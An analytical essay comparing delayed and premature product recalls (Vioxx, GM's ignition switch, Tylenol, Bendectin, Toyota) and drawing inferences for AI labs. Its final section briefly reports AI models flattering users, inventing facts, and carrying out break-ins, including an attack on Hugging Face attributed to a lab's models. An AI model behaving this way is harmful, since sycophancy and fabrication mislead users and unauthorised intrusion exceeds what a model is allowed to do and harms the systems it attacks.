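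In April 2001 Merck's internal analysis of two trials in Alzheimer's patients showed significantly more deaths among those taking Vioxx. The company did not promptly publish this finding or give it to the FDA, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, and the published trial reports called the drug "well tolerated". Merck also gave its sales staff a card for doctors that made Vioxx look many times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs and left out the VIGOR results. The FDA had prepared two reports on possible heart risks in February 2001 but required only new precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

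Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after another trial, APPROVe, had shown more heart attacks and strokes with the drug than with a placebo. By then over 80 million people had taken it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) multiplies this number by the trial's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients to suggest that Vioxx may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks and strokes. The true number is probably much lower, because the paper's own British data showed a clear increase in risk only after three months of continuous use, and many people took the drug for less time than that.

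They mainly asked whether patients' ordinary medical records could have revealed the danger sooner. They compared each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with that patient's use in earlier periods. A signal appeared within two years of the launch, more than three years before the withdrawal. This is encouraging, but they knew which drug and which harm to look for. The method also tends to make any new drug look dangerous, because its use is growing and a patient is more likely to be taking it in the later period whether or not it does harm. When they compared patients with similar people who had stopped taking Vioxx, the signal took three years to appear.

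Merck's board paid about $22 million for its own investigation, which John Martin, a former judge, carried out with 14 lawyers over 20 months. He concluded in 2006 that senior managers had acted appropriately. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana later let Merck withhold the interview notes from people who were suing it. A lawyer with no part in the litigation told the Los Angeles Times that Martin's finding "cannot possibly be surprising", because lawyers "are not paid to be impartial".

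### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) also hired a lawyer to investigate, and he was much more critical. From 2002, GM fitted some small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of position, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering and airbags. Engineers had heard about stalling cars by 2004 and classed the fault as an inconvenience to customers. In 2005 they considered and rejected repairs, partly because of the cost.

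Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, reported in 2014 that the engineers had not understood that the switch also disabled the airbags. A police officer in Wisconsin had made the connection in 2007, and GM had the officer's report on file. In 2006 an engineer had approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, so colleagues could not work out why only the older cars were failing. They put off a recall while they looked for the root cause, as the managers in Ball's experiment tended to do. An expert working for a dead driver's family discovered the change in 2013.

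GM began the recall in February 2014 and eventually extended it to 2.6 million cars. Roddel puts the associated deaths at 124. Valukas mostly blamed incompetence and neglect, but Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, in *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects*, name GM among carmakers caught deliberately hiding defects. Both descriptions may be accurate, but for different years. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case and admitted failing to tell its regulator about the defect, which some employees had understood well before the recall.

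### Tylenol

Johnson & Johnson's recall of Tylenol, a common painkiller, is the usual example of a company acting quickly. Seven people in the Chicago area died, the first on 29 September 1982, after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had filled with cyanide. The company first recalled the batches involved, then on 5 October all Tylenol capsules in the United States, about 31 million bottles worth over $100 million. It offered customers tablets instead, began selling capsules again in sealed packaging within weeks, and regained most of its lost sales within about a year.

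Johnson & Johnson's principles, a popular explanation for its quick recall in 1982, did not always have this effect. Ball and colleagues recount that in 2010 the FDA sanctioned the company for failing to recall several faulty products in time after numerous complaints. That was 28 years later and under different managers, but the circumstances of 1982 had also made a quick recall unusually easy.

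| | Vioxx | GM ignition switch | Tylenol |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first serious warning to withdrawal or recall | About 4½ years | About 9 years | 6 days |
| Cause of the harm | Disputed until 2004 | Known in part; the link to airbags was missed | Cyanide, identified within a day or so |
| Who was responsible | Merck | GM | An unknown criminal |
| Substitute | Other painkillers, harder on the stomach | A stronger switch | Tablets of the same drug |
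| Who held the evidence | Mostly Merck | Mostly GM | Police, doctors and the press |

Customers of all three companies had a substitute, so its availability does not explain why Johnson & Johnson was faster. Under the decision rule for recalls, a good substitute justifies removing a product on weaker evidence. Merck and GM did not follow that rule, and neither did Cutter when it had heated concentrate to sell.

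The other differences are harder to separate, because Johnson & Johnson had all the advantages at once in the Tylenol case. The harm was quick and clear. The company could recall the capsules without admitting a manufacturing fault, and it could not have hidden the deaths. Merck and GM each had to volunteer evidence against their own product. Ball's experiment supports the idea that a clear cause speeds up a recall, but no comparable experiment has tested the effect of an outside culprit or of public evidence.

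### Recalls that came too soon

Waiting is sometimes the right response to an early signal of harm. Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin, a medicine for nausea in pregnancy, in 1983 because of lawsuits alleging that it caused birth defects. Large studies found no such effect. After sales stopped, birth defects did not become rarer, but more pregnant women went into hospital with severe vomiting. American women had no approved version of the drug until 2013, when the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under another name.

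The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab was off the market for a shorter time. Its makers suspended it in February 2005 after patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection, and it returned in 2006 with safeguards because its benefits seemed to outweigh the harm. Some patients probably had relapses in the meantime that the drug would have prevented. But the makers used the pause to check other patients for the infection, so it is hard to call the suspension a mistake. Onakpoya and colleagues recommend such temporary suspensions while regulators investigate reported deaths. They also describe how Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, allowed it again in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

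It can be hard to say whether a recall came too early or too late. Toyota recalled almost ten million vehicles between 2008 and 2010 because of reports that they accelerated without warning. Ball and colleagues describe this recall as perhaps unnecessary. The clustering study, which Ball co-wrote, uses it as an example of harmful delay and associates the defect with 37 deaths. Each description has some basis. NASA engineers found no electronic fault that explained the reports, but some floor mats trapped the accelerator and some pedals stuck, and Toyota later admitted misleading the public about these problems.

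McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, complained that nobody knew whether the safety benefits of American car recalls justified their costs and risks, including the risk of a crash on the way to the dealer. That risk is small. The United States has somewhat more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so ten million owners who each drove ten miles for a repair would cause about one death.

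Researchers have found many late withdrawals but have no count of mistaken ones, and they may never get a good one. Evidence of harm accumulates while a dangerous product stays on sale, but once a safe product is withdrawn, there is no further use to show that it was safe. Some of the 462 withdrawn drugs were probably harmless, since 71 per cent of the decisions rested on case reports, which usually cannot prove that a drug caused the harm. That share fell to 35 per cent for drugs launched since 2000. The research on delay therefore shows that firms often act late, but not how much earlier they should have acted.

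### What applies to AI labs

None of these studies covers AI labs, so the comparisons are inferences. Labs seem likely to wait for a root cause too, and waiting could do more damage there because developers often can't say why a model behaves as it does, whereas GM's engineers could at least take a switch apart. But a lab can act before it knows the cause. OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before it had firmly established what went wrong.

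Just as managers trust doctors to catch defects, an AI developer may tolerate a model that invents facts because users are supposed to check its answers. Relying on users is more reasonable for a programmer who can test the code than for someone asking about symptoms, and it doesn't protect against a model that flatters them.

AI labs' disclosures might cluster as recalls do. Anthropic first disclosed its models' break-ins nine days after OpenAI had accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. The timing could suggest that Anthropic waited for another lab to go first so that its own disclosure would draw less attention, but OpenAI's announcement also gave Anthropic a good reason to search its own records. Two announcements are too few to show a pattern.

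Firms bear the cost of retrieving products because the products are physical, but software faults have sometimes required retrieval too. Medical device makers issued 523 recalls because of software between 2002 and 2010, according to *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, but only 13 of the notices mentioned that an upgrade would be available online. Most of the highest-risk recalls required company staff to visit the customer or the customer to send the device back. The developer of a hosted model does not have to arrange visits or returns.

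The model in *Before It's Too Late* suggests that firms are more tempted to delay a recall when their profits are large compared with its cost. Each extra car that GM sold with the faulty switch was another car to repair, whereas each extra user of a hosted AI model adds almost nothing to the cost of a rollback. That low cost should make developers quicker to act, but it could also tempt them to wait. A developer could decide to keep a release in use for now because it can always roll it back later, even though a rollback wouldn't undo the harm done in the meantime.

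Nobody can yet measure whether AI labs delay in this way. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* comes closest. It found that makers had recalled 43 of 903 such devices, a median of 458 days after approval, but that figure does not measure how long makers waited after the first sign of trouble. Regulators could make a proper study possible by requiring every AI incident report to state when the developer first learned of the problem, as the FDA does for device recalls, and by publishing the dates.
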